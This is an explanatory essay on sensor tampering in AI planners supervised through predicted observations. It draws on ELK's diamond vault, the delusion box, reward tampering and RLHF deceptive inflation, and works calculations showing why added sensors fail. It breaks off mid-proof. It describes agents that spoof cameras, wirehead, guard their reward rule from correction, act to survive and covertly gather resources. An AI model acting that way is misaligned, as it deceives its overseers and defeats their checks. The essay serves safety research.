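# Sensor Tampering and the Gap Between Predicted Observations and Predicted World States

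## How a planner is supervised through its predictions

Sensor tampering, also called measurement tampering, means making a sensor's readings look good without making the actual situation good. It is a standard problem in AI safety and is clearest in systems that plan by forecasting. Such a system predicts what its cameras and other sensors will record after each of many possible courses of action, then carries out the one whose predicted recording people like best. One course of action might leave the camera showing a diamond on its pedestal while a thief carries the real diamond away. The system would correctly predict the camera picture, and people would approve it.

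The *world state* is what is true in the environment, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. An *observation* is what the sensors record, such as a camera's video.

### The loop

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined security system that guards a diamond. The system is built around a *predictor*, or world model, which is a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, then predicts the footage that would follow. To do this, the predictor forms an internal representation of the situation, the *latent state*, and a *decoder* turns that representation into predicted footage. A person watches the predicted footage and judges whether the outcome is good. The designers then train a second model to predict such judgments, so the system can rate far more candidates than anyone could watch. The rating,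 whether from the person or the model, is the *approval score*. A *planner* proposes action sequences, runs each through the predictor, and executes the one whose predicted footage scores best.

The planner can simply search through every possible sequence of actions, or it can use learned shortcuts. In both cases, the world model predicts consequences, and the planner determines how to generate, evaluate and improve the candidates. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the same division of labour in current robot planners. Preferences between outcomes come from the score, not from the predictor.

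Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a working version in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent moves around a simulated arena, sees small first-person colour images, and has to eat three apples, in one variant without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 person-hours, and the team used their recordings to train a predictor that forecasts future frames through latent states. A contractor then watched clips of predicted footage and drew a curve of ratings between −1 and 1 for each clip. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and was negative near the edge. About ten hours of this work supplied the training data for the rating model, which rates one predicted frame at a time. The agent samples 128 random trajectories of 100 steps from the predictor and adds up the predicted ratings for each, plus a hand-written bonus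 for eating an apple. It executes the first 50 actions of the highest-scoring trajectory, then plans again.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a conventional reinforcement-learning agent. Between the two rounds of rating, the team searched for action sequences with extremely high or low predicted ratings and had a contractor rate the resulting clips to catch the rating model's mistakes. This corrects the model when the contractor can see the mistake in the clip.

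### Why anyone would supervise this way

People can often judge an outcome they could not have brought about themselves. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, the diamond's owner does not know how to work all the building's machinery, and many candidate action sequences are too complicated for any person to follow. The owner can still look at the predicted result and see whether the diamond seems to be there. If people approved only plans they understood step by step, the system could never use a plan beyond their understanding, and such plans are much of the reason for building it.

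A second reason to supervise a planner through its predictions is safety during training. An agent that learns only from experience has to fall off the edge to find out that falling is bad. In the apple experiment, the falls could happen in predicted footage instead, where they do no harm. Rahtz and colleagues have to assume that a human can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading for one, and this assumption fails when sensors are tampered with.

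Christiano and colleagues mention the option of not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, but they worry that the method may work so well that someone builds such systems anyway.

### States, readings and latent states

In the simplest notation, an observation is a function of the world state, o = O(s). This function may give the same reading for different states, in which case the reading cannot be used to tell which state is the real one.

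Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the observation as O(S; Θ), adding a second input Θ that describes how the readings currently relate to the features of the state that matter for the task. An agent tampers when it pushes Θ outside the range that the designers intended. Some changes in Θ are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. The definition refers to features that matter for the task because a robot can tamper without changing how the camera works. If it holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still records whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on the diamond.

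Christiano and colleagues give a fully exact example using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Observers see only the number of live cells in each 1000 by 1000 block. About 8 × 10²⁷ arrangements of a block give a count of five. One is the glider, a pattern that moves diagonally across the grid and always has five live cells. Five isolated cells give the same count, but they all die at the next step and the count drops to zero.

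A predictor that forecasts the counts well therefore has to track more than the counts. The predictor in this example holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid and discards every history that conflicts with the readings so far. That distribution is its latent state. The latent state matters for tampering because it can contain information that the readings leave out. However, a real predictor's latent state can be wrong about the world or omit things that people care about.

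### Where the score attaches

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* makes the predictor concrete as a variational autoencoder, a common type of generative model that passes its data through a compressed internal code. Call the footage up to the decision *before*, the candidate plan *action*, and the footage that follows *after*. The latent state z is a list of numbers. The model has three learned parts:

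- the prediction, p(z | before, action), which gives the latent states to expect if the system carries out the plan;
- the posterior, p(z | before, action, after), which gives the latent states that best explain events once the later footage is in;
- the observation model, p(after | z), which is the decoder.

Training adjusts all of them together to raise a lower bound on the probability of the real footage:

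log p(after | before, action) ≥ E[log p(after | z)] − KL(posterior ‖ prediction)

The expectation E is taken over latent states drawn from the posterior. The appendix's pseudocode draws them from the prediction instead, which departs from the textbook bound but doesn't affect the argument. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the footage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it penalises the model when the later footage contradicts its prediction.

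During planning, *after* does not exist yet, so the system can only draw z from the prediction and, if a picture is needed, decode it. The designers can score the decoded footage, as in the apple experiment. Visual foresight, an established robotics method that *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) uses as its test bed, also scores predicted video by its similarity to a goal. With this kind of score, two plans whose latent states decode to the same footage get the same score, however else those states differ.

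A planner can also score the predicted latent state directly, without generating an image. In many learned world models, according to *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns the observation into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and a reward model computes a rating from the result. Other planners do not use a learned rating. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a planner that encodes a photograph of the goal and ranks plans solely by the squared distance between each plan's predicted final latent state and that encoding.

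A planner of this sort is scored on how closely its predictions match the encoding of an image, not on the world state, even though the score never uses pixels directly. If a plan tricks the camera into recording that same image, the encoder returns the same code, and an accurate predictor will give the plan a perfect score. Putting the goal into words does not obviously change this. *Grounded World Model* (2026) specifies goals in language, inside a representation that video and text share. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) go further by having their model describe the predicted changes in the world state, which a trained critic compares with the goal. But the training text for those descriptions comes from video captions, so it is still based on what a camera recorded. A more ambitious version of this approach is to base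 the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world state, which depends on someone being able to interpret those beliefs.

Finally, the designers can add a component, the *reporter*, that takes z and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A person then rates the plan on the answers as well as the footage.

### Three different failures

A plan can score well and turn out badly without any tampering, and the remedies differ from case to case.

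In sensor tampering, the planner correctly predicts sensor readings that misrepresent the world. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

In *model exploitation*, the forecast itself is wrong, and the planner chooses the plan because of the error. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on DINO-WM, a publicly released world model, in a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. In one example, the model predicts that the final plan reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. Their planner samples 300 action sequences per round, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores, then samples around those. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds,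 then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted scores kept improving. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to selection. Some sequences score well because they reach the goal, and others only because the model's predictions about them are wrong. The longer the search runs, the more sequences of the second kind it can collect.

Let V(A) be the expected total reward of a policy A in reality, and M(A) the value that the world model implies for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, so that V(A) > V(B) but M(B) > M(A). The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for imperfect models once the set of available policies is large. A perfect model can't be exploited in this sense, because V and M are equal. Tampering is still possible with a perfect model, because it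 results from what the score measures rather than from prediction errors. If anything, a better predictor should make it easier to find a way of tampering that works, since it forecasts the doctored readings more reliably.

*Reward-function tampering* changes the rule that scores the readings and leaves the readings alone. In another hypothetical from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. The predict-and-score loop offers some protection. The planner scores every simulated future with its current rule, so a plan gains no score by rewriting the rule later. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimization (RF for reward function), and Christiano and colleagues note that their algorithm is an instance of it. The protection requires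 that the scoring rule affect the environment only through the agent's actions and rate states without regard to what the rule later becomes. An agent that foresees how a changed rule would alter its later choices may also have reason to protect the current rule from people who want to correct it. The design does not stop a planner from doctoring footage, because the current rule scores doctored footage highly.

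When a plan exploits an error in the agent's model, the agent soon receives readings that contradict its forecast, and it can replan from them. Replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0% in the maze task of *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026). After successful sensor tampering, however, the readings match the forecast, so comparing the two reveals no error, and the agent next plans from footage in which the task already looks finished.

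## The vault, the delusion box and other thought experiments

An agent that has tampered with its own sensors observes exactly what it aimed to observe. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would do this if they could set their own inputs at will. Ten years later, Christiano and colleagues asked the same question about a diamond vault, where the system can use only ordinary machinery. Neither work contains an experiment.

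### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an ideal agent is useful here because it pursues its goal extremely well, so a bad result must come from the goal and not from poor reasoning.

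The *delusion box* is a hypothetical device that sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives only the output. The agent writes the code for d, so each of its actions has two parts, an instruction to the inner environment and a program for the box. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign this a probability, P(DB), that is high enough for their argument.

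They then give the box to four agents, which differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much as it can over a fixed number of steps. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 every time. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P(DB), because the agent gets the full reward whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

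P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the average reward is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the box needs k observations to fake success, and reaching the goal without it takes l steps. The agent uses the box when P(DB) > 2^(k − l), if not sooner. For k = 3 and l = 10, this threshold is below 1%.

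The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that the environment contains a delusion box than in learning everything else about the environment. As soon as it believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence of observations and stops observing the world, which it might predict incorrectly.

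The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible by some distant date. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments that still fit its history h. The agent learns little from the box because it wrote the program that produces the box's output. Observations from the box can at best establish that the environment contains a box, so the agent needs the unaltered observations to learn more. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box. They argue this for a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

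Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that the result for the knowledge-seeking agent depends on what the box can do. If the box's programs could generate every observation with equal probability, the box would be a source of surprises too.

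Ring and Orseau say that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as designed, and suggest that it may be the best basis for a general AI. But it is designed to learn, which doesn't help someone who wants a diamond guarded, since a theft could be as informative as a night without one. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised, and proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the environment instead.

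The planner that scores predicted footage is closest to the goal-seeking agent, since both value only observations. The main difference is that a real system has no ready-made delusion box. Tampering takes effort and can fail, so whether the system tampers depends largely on whether faking the observations is easier than earning them. Later work dropped the separate box. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), every state of the environment has its own *self-delusion function*, which converts the true reward into the reward that the agent observes. An agent that alters its reward sensor to always report 1 has moved the environment into a state whose function returns 1 for every input.

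Ring and Orseau's second scenario suggests that a deluded agent is not harmless, even though it already has everything it wants. In this scenario, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either intact or replaced by a trivial program that always sets the box's output to 0. A reinforcement-learning agent can give itself the full reward exactly when its code is intact, so the optimal agent of this kind behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach one. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs information to stay safe but makes prediction errors when it takes in information.

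### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imagined building that guards the diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together in complicated ways to stop even sophisticated robberies. An AI system chooses the actuator commands using the predict-and-score loop. When a plan is too complicated for the owner to follow, the owner can judge it only by the predicted footage.

Christiano and colleagues compare three outcomes of such a plan:

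| What actually happens | Predicted footage | Judgment from the footage | True answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond on the pedestal | Good | Yes |
| A fake replaces the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Good | No |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a false picture | Diamond on the pedestal | Good | No |

The system could deceive its owner even if nobody built it to, because the search keeps any plan that scores well, and all three do. Even a careful owner could approve all three, because the footage shows nothing suspicious. More cameras would make a false picture harder to arrange, although the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, holds in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that no possible sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering.

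The judgment also depends on when the footage stops. In one variant, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. The screen rips long afterwards, and anyone who stops watching before then sees nothing wrong.

If the owner had true answers to the question in the last column, they could reject the bad plans without understanding how the theft worked. The question concerns a fact about a room, so it does not require a theory of what the system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Christiano and colleagues consider this one of the attractions of the problem.

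### How a normal picture can arise

Christiano and colleagues care about diamonds mainly as a stand-in for people. Suppose powerful AI systems run much of the world and the predicted footage shows humans living safe, ordinary lives. The expected explanation is that the systems met people's needs, people went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded them. The same footage could have other causes:

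- The data in the records does not come from the camera.
- The camera's photodetectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a human.
- The camera records human-shaped objects that are really automata.
- The humans are real, but they are actors trained to look happy.
- The original humans are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

The list starts at the recording and works back towards the people. A safeguard at one point does not protect the points further back. For example, securing the cable between the camera and the archive stops someone from replacing the data feed, but not from putting a screen in front of the lens.

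In all these cases, somebody had to do extra work to make things look normal. A screen in front of a camera could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone worked to produce that picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a method that can distinguish the expected causal history from all of these alternatives, but they do not ask for a description of what happened instead. They would accept "it just happened by chance" as an explanation of why a kidnapped person's double looks like the original, as long as the answer does not claim that the double is the same person living an ordinary day.

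ARC applied the idea to the diamond in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The reason is different even if the copy is perfect down to the last atom. A real diamond stays the same because its atoms resist small disturbances, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, we can plausibly say nobody stole it.

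An unusual history is a reason to look more closely at a plan, but it doesn't by itself show whether the plan is bad. If a fleeing thief drops the diamond and the vault's machinery catches it and puts it back on the pedestal, the next picture has a very unusual history, but the owner has lost nothing.

Another question is how far back the expected history goes. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in a man's brain that influence which number he names when asked to pick one at random. If he says 7, they accept "randomness" as the explanation, because an observer had no better account of the choice anyway. But if the machines make him answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, the explanation that he said so because he learned it in school is plainly false.

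In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Charlie Steiner doubted that such facts are "out there". He argued that what counts as the same diamond depends partly on how people model the world, and that a planner under pressure to score well may find the cases where the details of that model matter. Ramana Kumar doubted that the diamond's presence could be unambiguous if no set of observations would let a human detect it. ARC's side replied that one can construct toy universes where it is clear whether the diamond stayed, even though no sequence of actions would let a human find out. This is enough for the thought experiment, which needs only one clear theft, but it does not address Steiner's worry that a planner may find the unclear cases.

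### Does the predictor know?

The SmartVault is troubling because the information seems to be available inside the system. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor which correctly forecasts the result of a complicated tampering plan must in some sense "know" about the tampering. Otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room. They put quotation marks around the word and do not claim to have a formal definition. Instead they list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew better than the answer it gave. Applied to the vault, the features are roughly these:

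- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room.
- The true and false answers are very different.
- The fact has observable effects that people approximately understand.
- The model understands how people talk about such things, and it would answer correctly where people could work out the truth, if that helped it in training.
- The fact matters to the model's main task, so the best prediction would change if the fact were different.
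- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this is part of why the model predicts well.
- In the case at hand, because of that same feature, the model's output does much better in the real world than it would if the false answer were true.

Christiano and colleagues use this list of features to judge counterexamples. If a case clearly has every feature and the model still answers falsely, they count it as compelling evidence that the training method is inadequate, though a defender could still argue that the model did not really know the answer. They do not think all the features are necessary for knowledge, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model.

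Accurate prediction is stronger evidence that a predictor represents the tampering than that it represents the theft. Suppose a plan switches the camera to a recording. To forecast the footage, the predictor has to represent the switch, because without the switch the next frames might show an empty pedestal. After the switch, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond is. Tracking the diamond then does much less to help a predictor trained only on footage, so the predictor may no longer represent the diamond's location.

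A commenter on ARC's announcement raised a similar case, in which someone has connected the camera to a box that simulates what a human would expect to see. If a world model treats this state exactly like the genuine one, it makes the same predictions from then on, and those predictions contain no hidden knowledge of the difference. Someone on ARC's side replied that the model had brought the state about and had to reason about the tampering to predict the transition into it. If so, the knowledge is easiest to find at the moment of tampering, and a question about the whole course of events is more likely to get a true answer than one about the final scene. The commenter also observed that real events could disrupt the tampering and reveal that the diamond is missing, so continuing to represent the actual room could help a predictor stay accurate.

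ARC itself later raised a more radical doubt in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which is that a predictor might forecast the good-looking picture without containing anything that distinguishes a safe diamond from a doctored camera. The post illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, the Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes aⁿ, and divides by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560.

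In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a good picture, being prime to the diamond being safe, and being a Carmichael number to tampering. The test gives the same result for primes and Carmichael numbers, and no step in the calculation distinguishes them. Someone who searches for a number that passes the test and has some other property may end up with a Carmichael number if that property is rare among primes and common among composites. A planner searching for good-looking footage could end up with tampering in the same way.

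Some of the better primality tests are simple, but mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they had a fast, reliable one. Finding a procedure that works on ordinary cases therefore does not automatically provide a way to detect its exceptions. The post's author knows of no example in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. Even so, he guesses there is only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

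He also finds the situation extremely strange, because such a system would have a very tenuous grasp of what a human face or a diamond is. The owner would still lose the diamond, even if the system does not know what it is doing and so is not hiding anything. Supervision depends on whether anyone can extract the fact that the diamond is gone from the predictor, and accurate forecasts alone do not guarantee that.

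### Reasoning from the worst case

These scenarios show that a system can meet its stated objective perfectly and still defeat its purpose, even if it makes no prediction errors. They do not show how often this would happen, because Ring and Orseau treat the probability of a delusion box as an input, and the SmartVault scenario assumes that the search finds a tampering plan. How often a real search would find one depends on how hard the sensors are to fool, how hard the honest task is, and which plans the search considers.

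In the comments on ARC's announcement, the commenter who doubted the model's knowledge also argued that little would push a planner to find the narrow path to a tampered state, since that state scores no better than the genuine one. ARC's side answered that the difficulty of tampering stays about constant while honest success gets harder as people set more sophisticated tasks, so tampering eventually becomes easier. This is plausible if the sensors are fixed, but weaker if people improve them as the tasks get harder. The dispute is therefore partly about engineering, and a thought experiment cannot resolve it.

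In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a version of the story in which the planner covertly gathers resources and uses them to make the cameras show a false scene. He thinks this kind of failure is "pretty likely eventually, but it's far from certain", and that it might take a long time. But he sees nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world, and he considers that enough reason to reject human feedback as a complete solution and look for something better.

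*Eliciting latent knowledge* turns this standard into a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a model that gives a plainly false answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. The builder can try to show that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that the strategy would work there. If both attempts fail, the strategy is rejected, however unlikely that world may be.

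Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard mainly because a strategy that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work up to roughly human ability and then fail quickly, with little warning and too little time to invent a replacement. They also think the standard is practical, because researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. Working on paper also let researchers in 2021 study failures that models at the time were too weak to produce.

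One objection is that the breaker's worlds are too simple. In most of them the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies, which is tidier than any large neural network. Christiano and colleagues agree that real models will be messier, but see no reason why that would make honest answers easier to get. It would be odd for a method to work on real networks but fail on this simple case.

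Many machine-learning researchers object that theoretical work of this kind gets too little feedback from reality and is too loosely connected to actual risks. The theorists share many of these concerns. They answer that they must always be able to make a strategy or counterexample precise, and that if they try and can't, they count it as a failure and can learn from it. This is a reasonable check on whether an argument holds together, but it doesn't test whether the world in the argument resembles ours.

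Christiano and colleagues describe optimists who expect the problem to be manageable in practice. Some think that training models on questions with known answers will simply carry over to harder questions. Others think that people can use weaker systems whose work they understand to help solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. The worst-case method cannot refute either view, because both are claims about what is likely.

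The method can also reject useful strategies. A strategy that works in every system anyone ever builds still loses the game if the breaker can describe one coherent exception. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution, one with no such exception, exists. He and his colleagues say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with very little preparation, they would combine several strategies that their own counterexamples have already defeated.

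## Why approval of predicted observations cannot exclude tampering

When people judge plans by their predicted footage, a short calculation is enough to construct a coherent case in which they approve a plan that involves tampering. This holds for every possible judge.

### What a rating of footage can distinguish

Suppose plan A leads to footage o with probability P_A(o), and a judge gives that footage the rating r(o). The plan's score is its expected rating:

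S(A) = Σ P_A(o) · r(o)

The world state does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the score only by changing which footage is likely. If plan A guards the diamond, and plan B spoofs the camera so well that P_B(o) = P_A(o) for every o, then S(A) = S(B) under any rating rule. This holds even if the judge rates the same clip differently on different days, because r(o) can stand for their average rating. It also holds if the designers use the median or the worst rating instead of the average, because plans with the same distribution of footage have the same distribution of ratings.

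Most spoofs would be less than perfect. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are:

TV(A, B) = ½ Σ |P_A(o) − P_B(o)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no clip could come from both plans. For ratings between 0 and 1, the gap between the two scores never exceeds it:

|S(A) − S(B)| ≤ TV(A, B)

The gap between the two plans' expected ratings is Σ r(o) · [P_A(o) − P_B(o)]. It is largest in favour of plan A when the judge gives a rating of 1 to every clip that is more likely under A and 0 to every other clip. This maximum is the sum of the positive differences, which equals the total variation distance because each plan's probabilities add up to 1.

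A more attentive judge has a different r. Such a judge can catch a flaw in the spoofed footage that a careless one would miss, such as a shadow that repeats every ten minutes, but can't widen the gap beyond the total variation distance. The planner also searches for plans that score well with whichever judge the designers use, so if that judge marks down repeating shadows, the highest-scoring spoofs won't have them.

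If the judge sees the action sequence as well as the footage, the rating becomes r(o, a), so two plans with identical footage can get different ratings. However, the judge can only use the parts of the sequence they understand. If they can't tell what either plan's motor commands would do, they have no basis for rating the plans differently. They could reject every plan they don't understand, but this would also exclude the plans that make the system worth building.

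Carrying out the plan and judging the real footage doesn't help either, since successful tampering makes the real footage match the forecast. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes feedback based on simulated hindsight, distinguishes human misprediction, where people fail to foresee the later consequences of an interaction with an AI system, from partial observability, where they cannot see everything relevant. Hindsight corrects a misprediction once the consequences appear, but it exposes a spoofed camera only if the owner eventually sees evidence of the theft elsewhere.

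### A vault with 1,000 plans

Tampering can win even when its footage differs from honest footage. Imagine a vault system that chooses among 1,000 plans:

| What the plan does | Number of plans | Chance of a normal video | Is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards the diamond | 100 | 0.90 | Yes, whenever the video shows it |
| Loops an old recording into the camera feed | 1 | 0.99 | With probability 0.30, whatever the video shows |
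| Visibly loses the diamond | 899 | 0 | No |

The guarding plans sometimes produce an abnormal video, for example when a light fails or someone blocks the lens.

Suppose the owner picks a plan at random and sees a normal video. The chance of picking a guarding plan and getting a normal video is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09. For the looping plan it is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and the diamond is safe in 30% of those cases. Therefore

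P(safe | normal video) = (0.09 + 0.000297) / (0.09 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.992.

An owner who had tried thousands of random plans and checked the pedestal each time would reasonably trust a normal video.

But the planner picks the plan most likely to produce a normal video, which is the looping plan. The probability that the diamond is safe is now 30%, and the video cannot change this estimate because the video no longer depends on the diamond. The owner's 99.2% was correct for random plans, but it does not apply to a plan the planner chose for its video.

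Making the looping plan rarer would not help if the planner still examined every plan. A limited search would be safer. If the planner examined only 50 random plans, it would find at least one guarding plan more than 99% of the time and the looping plan only 5% of the time. But this advantage depends on guarding plans being common. If only one plan in 1,000 guarded the diamond, a random search would be as likely to find the looping plan as the guarding plan.

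Changing the rating rule would not fix the example. If the judge can only distinguish normal from abnormal videos, a rule that ranks guarding above looping has to rate abnormal videos higher, because guarding produces more of them. The 899 plans that visibly lose the diamond would then score highest.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for a choice between three actions, a, b and c. Action c is best, but it occasionally misfires and leads to the same state as a. Action b is worse than c, but it reliably leads to a state that looks exactly like c's intended result. If the human's choices favour that appearance, training selects b, because b produces it more reliably than c; if they favour the appearance of a, training selects a. Therefore, no way of choosing between observations leads training to favour c.

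A judge who can make finer distinctions does better. If the owner could recognise a failed light as harmless and rate that video as good, guarding could score up to 1.00, ahead of looping at 0.99. To match that score by looping, the planner would need a loop that never fails, or one whose failures look like a broken light.

### Adding sensors

The owner could also make spoofing harder by adding sensors, such as a scale under the pedestal or cameras that watch each other. Suppose a tampering plan has to spoof n sensors, each spoof succeeds independently with probability q, and a single failure exposes the plan. The plan then goes undetected with probability qⁿ. If guarding still looks normal 90% of the time, the owner needs this many sensors before guarding scores higher:

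| Chance that each spoof succeeds | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 |

With q = 0.99, tampering still scores higher with ten sensors (0.904 against 0.90) but lower with eleven (0.895). The owner needs roughly 0.105 / (1 − q) sensors, so if the planner is ten times less likely to fail at each spoof, the owner needs about ten times as many.

This calculation favours the owner because it assumes that new sensors never raise false alarms. If each one has an independent probability f of reporting a problem when the diamond is safe, guarding looks normal with probability 0.90 · (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is at least the chance that a spoof fails, tampering remains more likely than guarding to look normal, no matter how many sensors the owner installs. A false-alarm rate of 1% would cancel the whole benefit in the first row of the table.

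The independence assumption matters even more. If all the sensors send their readings over one data link, a planner that takes control of the link can replace every reading at once. An attack on the link that succeeds 99% of the time scores 0.99 whether there are ten sensors or ten thousand. Sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or software, any of which could be a single point of attack.

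Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. First, the approach may fail once sophisticated systems carry out complex plans, and even if it works, its success depends on the particular situation, so it does not meet their worst-case standard. Second, they consider it dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Even while the sensors work, that system would still be searching for ways to fool its owner and withholding what it knows about the result.

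Sensors are sufficient if some good plan produces normal readings more often than any bad plan the search can reach. In the vault, every plan that loses the diamond would have to trigger an abnormal reading more than 10% of the time. This condition might hold for a weak planner, or for one whose actions cannot affect the sensors, their surroundings or their wiring. But it must hold for every plan the search can reach, including plans nobody has thought of, so a better planner may break the condition even if the building stays the same.

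### What training on partial views rewards

The same problem arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method for training chat models. People compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour the reward model rates highly. Lang and colleagues analysed what happens when people see only part of what the system did.

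In this model, the system sees the complete state, while the human sees only observations that depend on it. Each sequence of states has a true value to the human, called its return G. The human uses the observations to form a belief about which states occurred, then calculates the expected return under that belief, G_obs. When comparing two behaviours, the human usually prefers the one with the higher G_obs, but sometimes chooses the other, more often when the two values are close. The RLHF algorithm treats G_obs as the true return because it is built on the false assumption that the human saw everything.

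A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be its average true return and J_obs(π) its average G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, if comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, RLHF favours the policies with the highest J_obs, which are those whose behaviour looks best.

They then distinguish two errors in the human's estimate. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy does, the errors satisfy

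E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is smaller but its true return is lower, meaning that it sacrifices real value to correct an unfavourable impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

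Their main theorem applies when RLHF prefers a policy π′ that is not truly optimal to a policy π* that is. It states that π′ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*. The proof takes a few lines. Since π′ looks better and is worse, J_obs(π′) − J(π′) is larger than J_obs(π*) − J(π*). Substituting the identity above and rearranging gives

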